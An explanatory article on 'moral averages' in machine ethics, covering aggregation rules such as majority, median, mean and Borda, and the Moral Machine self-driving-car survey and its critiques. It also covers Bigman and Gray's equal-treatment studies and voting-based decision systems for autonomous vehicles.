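# Averaging people's moral judgements to guide machines, and checking the result against ethics and law

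## What is a moral average?

A moral average is a single position on a moral question, computed from many people's judgements. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, have discussed using such averages to guide machines that must act where people disagree. Self-driving cars are the best-known case, but the idea also appears in the training of chatbots.

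*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) gave an early example with driverless trains, which already ran at airports and on some city metros. A train is out of control and approaching a fork. Five railway workers are on one track and a child is on the other. Some people will say the train should head for the child, because five deaths are worse than one. Others will say it should head for the workers, because she is a child or because they knew their job was dangerous. Leaving the question out of the program doesn't help much, since the train will still go down one of the tracks.

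An engineer who has to settle on one answer could use their own, or could find out what people in general think and build that in. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) calls the second approach "social choice ethics" and discusses several reasons for it, such as the thought that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The name comes from social choice theory, the study of how individual votes, preferences or judgements combine into collective ones (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

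### Majority, median and mean

A moral judgement is a person's view that an act is right or wrong, or that one act is morally better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's subjective comparison of two options, unlike the impersonal statement that one option is better. A driver might prefer a car that protects its passengers however much that harms others, and still judge it wrong to build one. A survey can measure either, depending on how its questions are worded.

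A moral average is a summary of the moral judgements collected in a survey. One kind is the majority verdict, the option that more than half of the people judge right. Another is the mean verdict, the option with the highest mean rating, which is the sum of its numerical ratings divided by the number of people. The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are ordered from lowest to highest. The output of a statistical model fitted to people's answers is also a moral average.

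They need not agree. Let five people rate an action from −10 (gravely wrong) to +10 (clearly right), with zero as the neutral point. Three of them give it +1 and two give it −10. The majority verdict is in favour, three to two. The median is +1, also in favour. The mean is

(1 + 1 + 1 − 10 − 10) / 5 = −17 / 5 = −3.4,

which is against. Nobody has made a mistake in the arithmetic. A majority vote counts heads, while a mean also counts how strongly each person feels, and in this group the supporters barely lean towards the action while the opponents think it terrible. With three ratings of +1 on the other side, the two opponents only have to go below −1.5 each for the mean to turn negative. The majority and the median would stay where they are however far down the opponents went.

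The mean uses more of the information than the majority verdict does, but it also assumes more. Adding one person's −10 to another person's +1 makes sense only if both are using the same scale, and they may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem for measures of welfare, and it also applies to ratings. If each person's numbers are on a private scale, multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten changes nothing about what that person thinks, but it can change the sum. Suppose the two opponents simply like big numbers, and their −10 means what the others would express as −1. On a common scale the mean is then (3 − 2) / 5 = +0.2, which makes the action acceptable. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the majority verdict, because that verdict ignores strength of feeling altogether.

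So "people on average approve" is incomplete until someone names the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual judgements into one position.

### What people think, what is right and what the law allows

Even after the averaging rule is fixed, a moral average only describes people's judgements. "Most people would have the train spare the five workers" is a descriptive claim, which a good survey can confirm or refute. "The train ought to spare the five workers" is a normative claim. "The operator may program the train to spare the five workers" is a legal claim if "may" means "is legally permitted to", and it can be checked against statutes and court decisions. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Inferring the normative claim from the descriptive one requires an extra premise, such as that whatever most people judge right is right, or that it is fair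 to govern a shared machine by majority opinion. Most of the argument about moral averages is about whether any such premise is sound.

Allen and colleagues expected some philosophers to complain that bringing psychology into machine ethics confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. They replied that it is too early to exclude psychology, since having the right emotional reactions may be a crucial part of normal moral development. That seems fair, but it doesn't make a survey result a moral conclusion. Most research has also been on the descriptive side. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate the moral reasoning of AI, points to validated instruments for measuring people's values and to large datasets such as the Moral Machine, a survey of self-driving-car dilemmas, but finds comparatively little work on representing normative ethics in computers.

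Philosophers' accounts of what makes an act right are not based on surveys. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being across everyone affected. Enough small benefits to many people can therefore outweigh a serious harm to one.

Kantian ethics, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, starts from the idea that every person has a dignity that may not be traded for benefits to others. A Kantian therefore refuses to treat anyone merely as a means, even when doing so would benefit more people than it harms.

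Contractualists hold that right acts follow principles that people could agree to. In T. M. Scanlon's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is right if no one could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. John Rawls asked which basic rules for a society people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in that society they would occupy.

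*Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, retells a case of Scanlon's that shows how sharply these theories can differ. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has another hour to run. His injury will not get worse if they wait. A utilitarian has to add up the viewers' disappointment, and with enough viewers the sum could exceed Jones's pain. A contractualist of Scanlon's kind compares complaints one person at a time. No single viewer loses anything close to what Jones would suffer, so the size of the audience doesn't matter.

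Neither of these procedures is a moral average. The mean verdict adds up opinions about right and wrong, whereas a utilitarian adds up well-being, though the two can look alike because both involve a sum. In a town of convinced Kantians, the majority, median and mean verdicts will all be to rescue Jones at once, and a utilitarian could consistently hold that the whole town is mistaken.

### Top-down and bottom-up machine ethics

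Wherever a machine's ethics come from, engineers need a way to build them in. In *Artificial morality* (2005), Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach sorted the ways of doing this into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines with some ethics built in, calls this the most influential scheme in the field.

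In a top-down approach, the designers choose a theory or a set of rules and write it into the software, which then checks possible actions against it. The standard example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A robot must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that would break the law against harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. Fisher and colleagues point out that these laws soon fail to give guidance, for instance when a machine can prevent either a grave harm to one person or a lesser harm to several. An advantage of explicit rules is that engineers can in principle prove that the program follows them. But the rules are hard to write, because common-sense morality is vague in places and contradicts itself in others, and nobody had a complete formal version of it.

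A bottom-up system learns from examples, somewhat as a child does. The designers collect many situations with a judgement attached to each, and a learning algorithm finds the pattern. This doesn't require a finished moral theory, but it does require examples labelled with the right answers, and people disagree about those, including moral philosophers. The system may also be unable to explain its choices, and Tolmeijer and colleagues add that it risks learning the wrong rule or failing on cases unlike its training examples.

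People often use moral averages to label examples, sometimes without calling them that. When the people labelling an example disagree, somebody has to choose the label. According to *Are You the A-hole?* (2026), a paper on merging moral judgements from many annotators, most labelling projects still rely on consensus methods such as the majority vote.

Chatbots are a current example. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which annotators pick the better of two responses from a language model. The developers then fit a scoring function to these choices and train the model to produce responses that score well. On the standard statistical reading, each response has one right score, and disagreement among annotators is noise around it. That is reasonable if one annotator has misread the question. But if two annotators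 understand the question and disagree because they hold different values, the score is a collective verdict, and the fitting procedure is an aggregation rule that nobody chose for its fairness.

A moral average doesn't require machine learning. A designer could survey people, compute the majority verdict and program it into a car as a fixed rule.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum's main claim is that designers who use averaging still have to make moral choices of their own. Society has no single aggregate view for a machine to look up. The result depends on whose views designers count (standing), how they find out what those people think (measurement), and how they combine the results (aggregation). The puzzle of the five raters concerned only aggregation, because the people and their ratings were already given.

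Standing is the easiest decision to overlook. Baum's example is the speed of a self-driving car. Going faster saves the occupants time, while going slower saves energy and pollutes less, which is good for almost everyone else. Baum cites a study in which the car's programming made a 13% difference to its energy efficiency per mile, which becomes a large difference in energy use over a worldwide fleet. If the car learns its driving style from its riders, which seems modest and respectful of the customer, then nobody outside the car has standing, including the cyclist in the next lane and people on another continent who live with the emissions.

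Children are another hard case. Elections exclude them, and about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum thinks excluding them may do limited harm if parents have standing, because parents care a great deal about how their children fare, although young people differ from their elders on some questions. Future generations are in a weaker position. They could vastly outnumber everyone now alive, and people tend to value future events and future people less than present ones. An average over the living could therefore neglect them badly even if everyone answered honestly. Nonhuman animals raise a similar problem. AI systems raise a stranger one, because anyone who can copy a system with standing can multiply its votes.

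Different ways of measuring even one person's values can give different results. Baum imagines an environmentalist who happens to drive fast. If her car logs her driving, the data will indicate that she wants speed, but if it gives her a questionnaire, her answers will indicate that she wants to save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and either has some claim to capture her real view. A review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present reported discount rates from −6%, at which a future gain is worth more than a present one, to infinity, at which it is worth nothing. Baum attributes much of that spread to the method of measurement. No method can directly measure the views of people who don't exist yet, so the designer has to choose someone alive to answer for them.

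Baum's real example of failed aggregation is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Users could in effect vote as often as they liked, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many others did not want. Giving each person one vote might have worked better.

Designers cannot hand all of these choices over to the machine. Even if they told it to find out whom society thinks it should listen to, they would first have to decide whom it polls, how it asks, and how it combines the answers. Whoever it polled would already have standing in that poll. Baum compares this to the history of voting in the United States and elsewhere, where women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

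Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, approach the same difficulty more sympathetically. They want everyone affected by an AI system to count as a stakeholder, which will often include the general public, and they accept that different groups may deserve different weight at different stages of development. They suggest that a democratic process should set the weights, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. This would take a good deal of power away from the company, but it leaves open who appoints the council.

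Baum's argument seems right about how the process starts but less decisive about where it can lead. The men who first held the vote eventually extended it, and a machine that began with a narrow poll might widen it in the same way. But future people and cattle can't campaign for inclusion, so they depend on somebody else to raise the matter. Baum also grants that averaging can reduce, though not eliminate, how far designers impose their own views. The problem of standing remains even without averaging. A designer who builds utilitarianism into a car must still decide whether the well-being of future generations counts. If it does, the car will probably drive more slowly, much as it would if those generations had a vote.

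## What do large surveys of moral judgement show, and what do they miss?

The best-known collection of moral judgements about machines comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

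### How the Moral Machine worked

Each session has 13 dilemmas. Each group in a dilemma has between one and five members from a cast of twenty characters, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve dilemmas test six features, two for each: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth is random. In every dilemma the website also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine features produce about 26 million possible dilemmas, so people rarely see the same one twice.

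Randomising lets the researchers isolate each feature. A group of children is as likely to be in the car's path as out of it, so if children survive more often than elderly people over millions of decisions, their position on the road can't be the reason. The effect size is a difference between two probabilities. For age it is

P(younger group spared) − P(older group spared) = 0.49.

One of the two groups always survives, so their probabilities of being spared add up to 1, and the younger group's is (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745. Visitors therefore spared the younger group in about three out of four decisions. An effect of 0 would mean they spared both groups equally often, and an effect of 1 would mean they always spared the younger one. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effect sizes as numbers, and the last column of the table converts them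 the same way.

| Preference | Effect size | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
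| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The last column counts decisions, not people. The figure for age could mean that three quarters of visitors always spare the young and the rest always spare the old. But it would be about the same if 49% of visitors always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, since half of the second group's decisions would favour the young by chance (0.49 + 0.51 / 2 = 0.745). A narrow majority would then think age irrelevant. Because the effect size is a mean, it doesn't show on its own whether most visitors think a car should consider age at all.

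The ranking of the nine preferences also depends on which dilemmas the website shows. In the data behind the table, dilemmas about gender always set men against women, and dilemmas about age always set younger people against older ones. Awad and colleagues note in their supplement that adding dilemmas between similar groups, such as children against children, and giving them equal weight would halve the effects for species, age, gender, fitness and status. When both groups are children, half of the children die whatever the visitor does. The effect for number of lives would stay the same, the one for legal crossing would grow, and those for age and species would fall to about 0.25 and 0.29. Awad and colleagues single out the three strongest preferences, for people, for more lives and for the young, as possible building blocks for machine ethics. With this equally reasonable mix of questions,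 legal crossing would rank second and the preference for the young would drop to fourth.

### Western, Eastern and Southern countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, computing the nine effects separately for each. They converted each effect into a standard score, the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the average country. An algorithm then grouped countries with similar scores into three clusters.

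The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people than respondents in the other clusters, and a weaker preference for sparing people over pets. The three clusters hardly differed on whether to spare pedestrians over passengers, or people crossing legally over jaywalkers.

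These differences are mostly in how strongly people hold a preference. A country can score far below average on a preference that its people still hold, and in nearly all countries respondents favoured women at least a little. Among the 492,921 visitors who gave details about themselves, no group defined by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. But these differences can produce opposite verdicts when two features conflict. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that in Eastern countries the preference for sparing the young was weaker than the preference for sparing people who obey the law. If a child is crossing on red and an elderly man on green, an Eastern majority could therefore save the man and a Southern majority the child.

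Some of the variation between countries fits what social scientists already knew about them. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes showed a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people. Those in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues regard these correlations as a sign that the answers reflect something real, despite the way they recruited people.

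### Who answered

The researchers let anyone who came across the website take part, as often as they liked. Among visitors who filled in the optional questionnaire, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The effects had the same direction and order when the researchers kept only each person's first completed session, so repeat visits did not matter much.

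Awad and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance for the United States by giving extra weight to underrepresented groups, so that the mix of age, gender, income and education matched census data. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is reassuring, but the correction assumes that people who seek out a website about fatal crashes make the same moral judgements as demographically similar people who don't.

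*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) provides stronger evidence, from simpler questions put to samples that roughly matched the American and British populations. When forced to choose, 96.1% of people would save children rather than elderly people, and 87.7% would save women rather than men. So the direction of the Moral Machine results is probably not peculiar to young men on the internet, at least in those two countries.

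A random sample of the population would solve most of the remaining problems. Awad and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test nine features at once on representative samples from hundreds of countries, but a government that only wants to know what its own citizens think needs a sample from just one country, which is much easier to get.

How much each country should count in a worldwide average is a question of standing, which no sampling method or better data can settle. The published totals give most weight to countries with many respondents, such as the United States, Russia and Germany. Weighting countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting them by population would give India and China far more influence than any other country. Awad and colleagues consider each option defensible but open to criticism.

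### The missing option of equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine cannot answer that the car should treat two people equally. Bigman and Gray suspected that this omission had created some of the preferences. They asked one plain question about each feature, such as whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. They randomly assigned 2,352 people to a version with only those two answers or a version that added a third, to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

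When equal treatment was offered as a third answer, 77.3% chose it for young and old people, and only 22.2% wanted to save the children. For gender, 97.9% chose equal treatment, but when the choice was between more and fewer lives, 60.0% still wanted to save the larger group.

In a reply published with the comment, Awad and colleagues objected that the third answer was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. They argued that fewer people would pick the same policy if it were described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem and run a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features.

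| Feature | Saved the favoured group when forced | Chose equal treatment, first wording | Chose equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 87.7% (women) | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 96.1% (children) | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number of lives | 99.6% (more lives) | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The wording seems to matter a good deal. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 percentage points on age and 22 on the number of lives when the wording changed, although some of the drop may be due to the change of sample, since the second study used an online panel and included no British participants. A majority still wanted the car to ignore age, and larger majorities wanted it to ignore fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). However, 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obey the law.

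The 96.1% for the children in one column and the 61.1% for ignoring age in another can be consistent, because someone can want the car to ignore age and still think that if it must choose by age, it should save the child. This person ranks equal treatment first, saving the young second and saving the old last. A survey that offers only the last two options records only that they prefer saving the young to saving the old. For a real car, their first choice is the important one, because an engineer can always build a car that doesn't take age into account.

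Awad and colleagues also replied that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when they clicked, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished. The arithmetic is right, but Bigman and Gray's results suggest that people who would like the car to ignore age don't ignore it when they have to choose. Otherwise, the forced-choice version would have come out much closer to fifty-fifty.

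The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from nine sliders, one for each feature, that visitors could adjust after a session. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave 585,531 sets of answers. The most common position was away from the middle for species, number of lives, age and obeying the law, but in the middle for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course. The result for social status was surprising, because visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but mostly chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas had revealed a bias that visitors would be unhappy to see a car act on.

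Paulo and colleagues are doubtful about the sliders because each one started at a position the website had estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. A visitor who moved the age slider to the middle was admitting that their last 13 answers had been wrong, and people like to be consistent. This worry seems fair, and a survey could avoid the problem by starting every slider in the same place or showing the sliders first.

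The two data sets differ mainly on age, so the dispute is narrower than it looks from the exchange. In both, the most common answer on gender, fitness and status is that the car should ignore them. Both also show clear support for saving more lives.

In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% rejected the one that took personal features into account. That car used age, gender and status together, so the result doesn't show which of these features people objected to. Anyone who wanted to protect children but was appalled by discrimination against the poor had to reject the car too.

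A third option is easy to add but harder to define, because a car that ignores age still has to hit someone. Paulo and colleagues think that Bigman and Gray meant a car that disregards personal features and stays in its lane, but that participants may have pictured a coin toss. With unequal groups, a coin toss would kill the larger one about half the time, and almost nobody in these studies wanted to save fewer people. A better question would describe what the car does, such as "it brakes and stays in its lane whoever is there". No wording is perfectly neutral, so researchers would also need to try several and publish how much the answers vary. This would show how large the framing effects are, though it would not remove them.

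The choice of features needs the same care. The Moral Machine left out race, religion and disability. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if it had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but it would have been absurd to conclude from this that people want to share the road with racist cars.

### Passengers, pedestrians and onlookers

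The Moral Machine shows visitors flat drawings of dilemmas that they aren't in themselves. Some researchers have instead put people at the wheel of a virtual car. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) reviews this work and cites growing evidence that what people call right in a dilemma can differ from what they do in one. In one study it describes, people programming a self-driving car sacrificed its occupants more readily than people steering in a simulator.

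Kallioinen and colleagues tested how viewpoint affects moral judgement. In their first study, 184 people watched near-collisions in virtual reality as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer, and chose which of two manoeuvres was more acceptable. Some saw a human driver and others a self-driving car. The animation stopped just before impact.

Viewpoint made no clear difference when both groups at risk were pedestrians. By statistical estimate, 71% would rather endanger a group of adults than a smaller group that included children, and 84% would endanger people on the pavement to avoid twice as many on the road. Viewpoint did make a difference when the car could save two pedestrians only by driving off a cliff. Overall, 53% found driving off the cliff more acceptable, but the odds of choosing it were about five times as high among observers as among passengers. When the alternative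 to hitting the pedestrians was hitting a parked van, 99% would endanger the car's occupants. The obvious explanation is that people expected the occupants to survive the collision.

Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 67 for the van and 44 for the cliff. In the dilemma with children, the observers were among the least sure, at about 36 whichever way they chose, which fits poorly with the idea that a detached onlooker sees most clearly. The Moral Machine never collected confidence ratings, so its data can't distinguish people who were torn from people who were certain. Adding a confidence question would fix that with almost no extra effort.

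The second study used short online animations with 368 people. In one dilemma, a car could either hit between one and four pedestrians or swerve into a passing freight train and endanger the car's occupant. When the driver was human, the answers depended heavily on viewpoint. People who saw the scene as a pedestrian favoured swerving even to save one person, while observers favoured it only when there were four. For self-driving cars, the viewpoints largely agreed. This is encouraging for averaging opinions about self-driving cars, although the cliff dilemma suggests that agreement may break down when the passengers are sure to die.

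Neither study gave the same dilemmas to some people as text and to others in virtual reality. Kallioinen and colleagues found that their participants' judgements resembled the actions of people in earlier driving simulations, and concluded that the gap between judging and acting may be small for traffic dilemmas. This comparison is suggestive at most, because the experiments used different people and scenes. Randomly assigning people to text or virtual reality would only partly answer whether judgements match actions, because nobody in a simulator is in danger.

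A survey designer can also randomise the viewpoint or show each person both sides. The researcher must then decide what share of the answers should come from the passenger's viewpoint and what share from the pedestrian's, which is again a question of standing. People's judgements may also differ from what they want for themselves. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey by members of the Moral Machine team, in which 76% said they would prefer cars that save the most lives. When people rated their willingness to buy a car on a scale up to 100, the median was 19 for a car that might sacrifice them and 50 for one that would protect them and their families.

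### Probability and severity

The Moral Machine's scenarios contain no uncertainty. They assume that a car can identify one pedestrian as an executive and another as homeless, and can predict exactly who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic, and say they did it to keep the project manageable.

Krügel (2024) gathers the objections in a doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. One is that cars may hardly ever face such dilemmas, because a car with enough control to choose where to go could probably have avoided the crash. Kallioinen and colleagues mention the reply that these dilemmas stand for conflicts that emerge over many journeys. For example, a fleet of cars that keeps slightly further from lorries and slightly closer to cyclists will injure more cyclists over the years, even if no car ever has to choose between two lives.

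This reply seems right, but it makes the missing probabilities a bigger problem, because the surveys should then cover small shifts of risk. Suppose one path carries a 1% chance of killing a cyclist and another a 5% chance of breaking a driver's arm. An engineer who only wants to avoid collisions picks the first path, and someone who cares enough about severity picks the second. A survey in which every outcome is certain death can't distinguish between these two people.

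Krügel ran two survey projects that added risk to trolley-style dilemmas and asked people to trade the probability of a collision against its severity. Both mattered to participants, so a car that only minimised its number of collisions would not match their judgements. In a third project, people strongly preferred cars that can detect that they have hit someone and respond properly, and they were willing to pay for the technology. Whether cars should have this technology is a moral question that involves no dilemma, and according to Krügel, current rules don't require it.

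A better survey can include risk, but each new feature multiplies the number of possible dilemmas, so researchers would have to drop some of the old features or recruit far more people. Real differences in risk on a single manoeuvre may also be tiny, and most respondents probably could not meaningfully compare one chance in a million with one in 100,000.

### People who change their answers

All of these surveys treat a person's answers as fixed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, checked this by asking the same people the same questions about kidney transplants again. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and expected years of life gained.

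Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices came back twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise the choices. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

For each repeated choice, the researchers found the answer a person gave most often and calculated

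stability = times the person gave that answer / times the person saw the choice.

Someone who saw a pair of patients ten times and picked the same one eight times has a stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and more often when the advantages were more evenly split, which is also when a machine would most need guidance.

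How much this distorts a moral average depends on who wavers. Suppose 70% of people lean towards patient A, and everyone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time. A single survey would then find 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% for A. A keeps its majority, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to 24, so effect sizes from one-off surveys will tend to understate how firmly people lean. A larger sample doesn't correct this. The distortion gets worse if one side wavers more than the other. If 55% lean towards A and waver 20% of the time, while B's supporters never waver, the survey finds only 0.55 × 0.8 = 44% for A and wrongly shows a majority for B.

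Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each person's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group whose answers were least stable than for the most stable group. A single language model trained on everyone's answers reduced the gap to 5 points but made more errors for every group. For the least stable people, predictions also tended to be worse when the training answers were older.

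Repeating questions, as this study did, lets researchers measure how much people's answers waver and correct for it. The Moral Machine could have done the same with a few of its 13 dilemmas. It is less clear what to do about changes that are not random. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or working out what they thought, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, so researchers who want to count only changes of mind have to ask people for their reasons.

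## How are many judgements turned into one position?

However carefully researchers measure people's judgements, they still need a rule for combining them. With two options and one vote per person, choosing a rule is fairly easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952, which shows that majority rule is the only rule that meets four requirements. It gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to the votes, so that someone who switches to an option never harms it and always breaks a tie in its favour. A rule that lets a car swerve only when two thirds of people favour swerving doesn't treat the options alike, because staying on course needs only a little over a third of the votes.

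May's theorem doesn't cover three options, and a car may well have three, such as braking in its lane, swerving left and swerving right.

### Majority and Borda

Suppose five people rank three options. Three rank A first, B second and C last, and the other two rank B first, C second and A last. A majority ranks A first, so A beats both B and C in head-to-head votes, each by three to two.

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a person ranks below it.

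| Option | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6. Two people rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. Moravian University's textbook page *Borda Count* gives a similar example, in which Seattle loses despite being the first choice of 51% of voters. It says people sometimes call the rule consensus-based because it can favour a broadly acceptable option over one with majority support.

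Whether B is the better compromise depends on how strongly people feel, which the rankings don't record. B looks sensible if the two people who put A last find it appalling, but if they barely care which option wins, the Borda count has overridden a majority for the sake of a mild preference. The rule treats the places in a ranking as equally spaced, which is an unchecked assumption about strength of feeling.

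C also has more influence than it seems to deserve. It has no chance of winning, but without it A beats B by three points to two.

### The median, the mean and the midpoint

When people give numbers instead of rankings, the usual candidates are the median and the mean. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, treat both as members of one family. Let xᵢ be person i's number and wᵢ the weight that person gets. The collective position is the number s that makes

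Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − s|^p

as small as possible. Each term is one person's distance from the collective position, and p controls how much the large distances matter. With p = 1, one person who is ten units away counts as much as ten people who are one unit away, and the result is the median. With p = 2 the distances are squared, and the result is the mean. As p grows towards infinity, only the largest distance matters, and the result is the midpoint between the two most extreme people.

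Lera-Leri and colleagues tried this on data from 34 European countries. They used the share of citizens who consider religion important in their lives as each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness, with 0.5 as neutral. The measure is crude, and they offer the exercise only as an illustration. The table applies the three rules to their figures, with equal weights, and to the earlier example of five raters (three at +1 and two at −10).

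| p | Result | Five raters | 34 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Median | +1 | anything from 0.48 to 0.51 |
| 2 | Mean | −3.4 | 0.53 |
| ∞ | Midpoint of the extremes | −4.5 | 0.58 |

For p = 1, Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.504 when countries count equally and 0.444 when they count by population, which changes the verdict from religiosity to permissiveness. With equal weights, however, the median rule gives a tie. Seventeen of the countries are above 0.5 and seventeen below, so every position between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 fits equally well, and 0.504 is the one their algorithm returned. Weighting by population breaks the tie because large countries such as Germany, France and Britain lean towards permissiveness.

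With p = ∞, the result is 0.58 whichever weights are used, halfway between Georgia at 0.94 and the Czech Republic at 0.22. This protects whoever is furthest from the group, but it means two countries determine the result for all 34. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 "utilitarian" and p = ∞ "egalitarian", though the formula measures disagreement rather than well-being.

### From 18 million choices to one set of weights

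All of these rules need each person's view of the available options. A car in an emergency will face options that nobody has ranked, and it can't stop to survey people. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents a system designed to address this problem. The researchers intended it only as a last resort, when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

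The analysis started with 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine. It described each option with 23 numbers for whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were of each of the twenty characters, and how many in total.

The system then estimates a preference vector for each person, which is a list of 23 weights called β. To score an option x, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as β · x. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model treats the score as an average around which a person's actual evaluation varies randomly. The probability that the person chooses option x over option z is

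P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two options have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If x is ahead by 1 it is 84%, and if x is ahead by 2 it is 98%. For each visitor, the fitting procedure looks for the weights that make that visitor's answers most probable.

Next, Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the vectors of all N people:

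mean β = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

The purpose of averaging the models into one vector is speed, since a car has no time to run 1.3 million models before a crash. In a new dilemma, the car only has to score each option with the mean vector and choose the highest-scoring one.

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that the choice between majority, Borda and other voting rules makes no difference here, because of a property they call swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that places A above B is held by at least as many people as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. They proved that under their model the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others. They also proved that any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will rank such an option first, possibly in a tie. Borda and the common majority-based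 rules all meet these conditions.

The earlier example with five people shows why the rules can disagree in other cases. Three people rank the options A, B, C and nobody ranks them B, A, C, which favours A. But two people rank them B, C, A and nobody ranks them A, C, B, which favours B. Neither A nor B swap-dominates the other, so majority and Borda can pick different winners.

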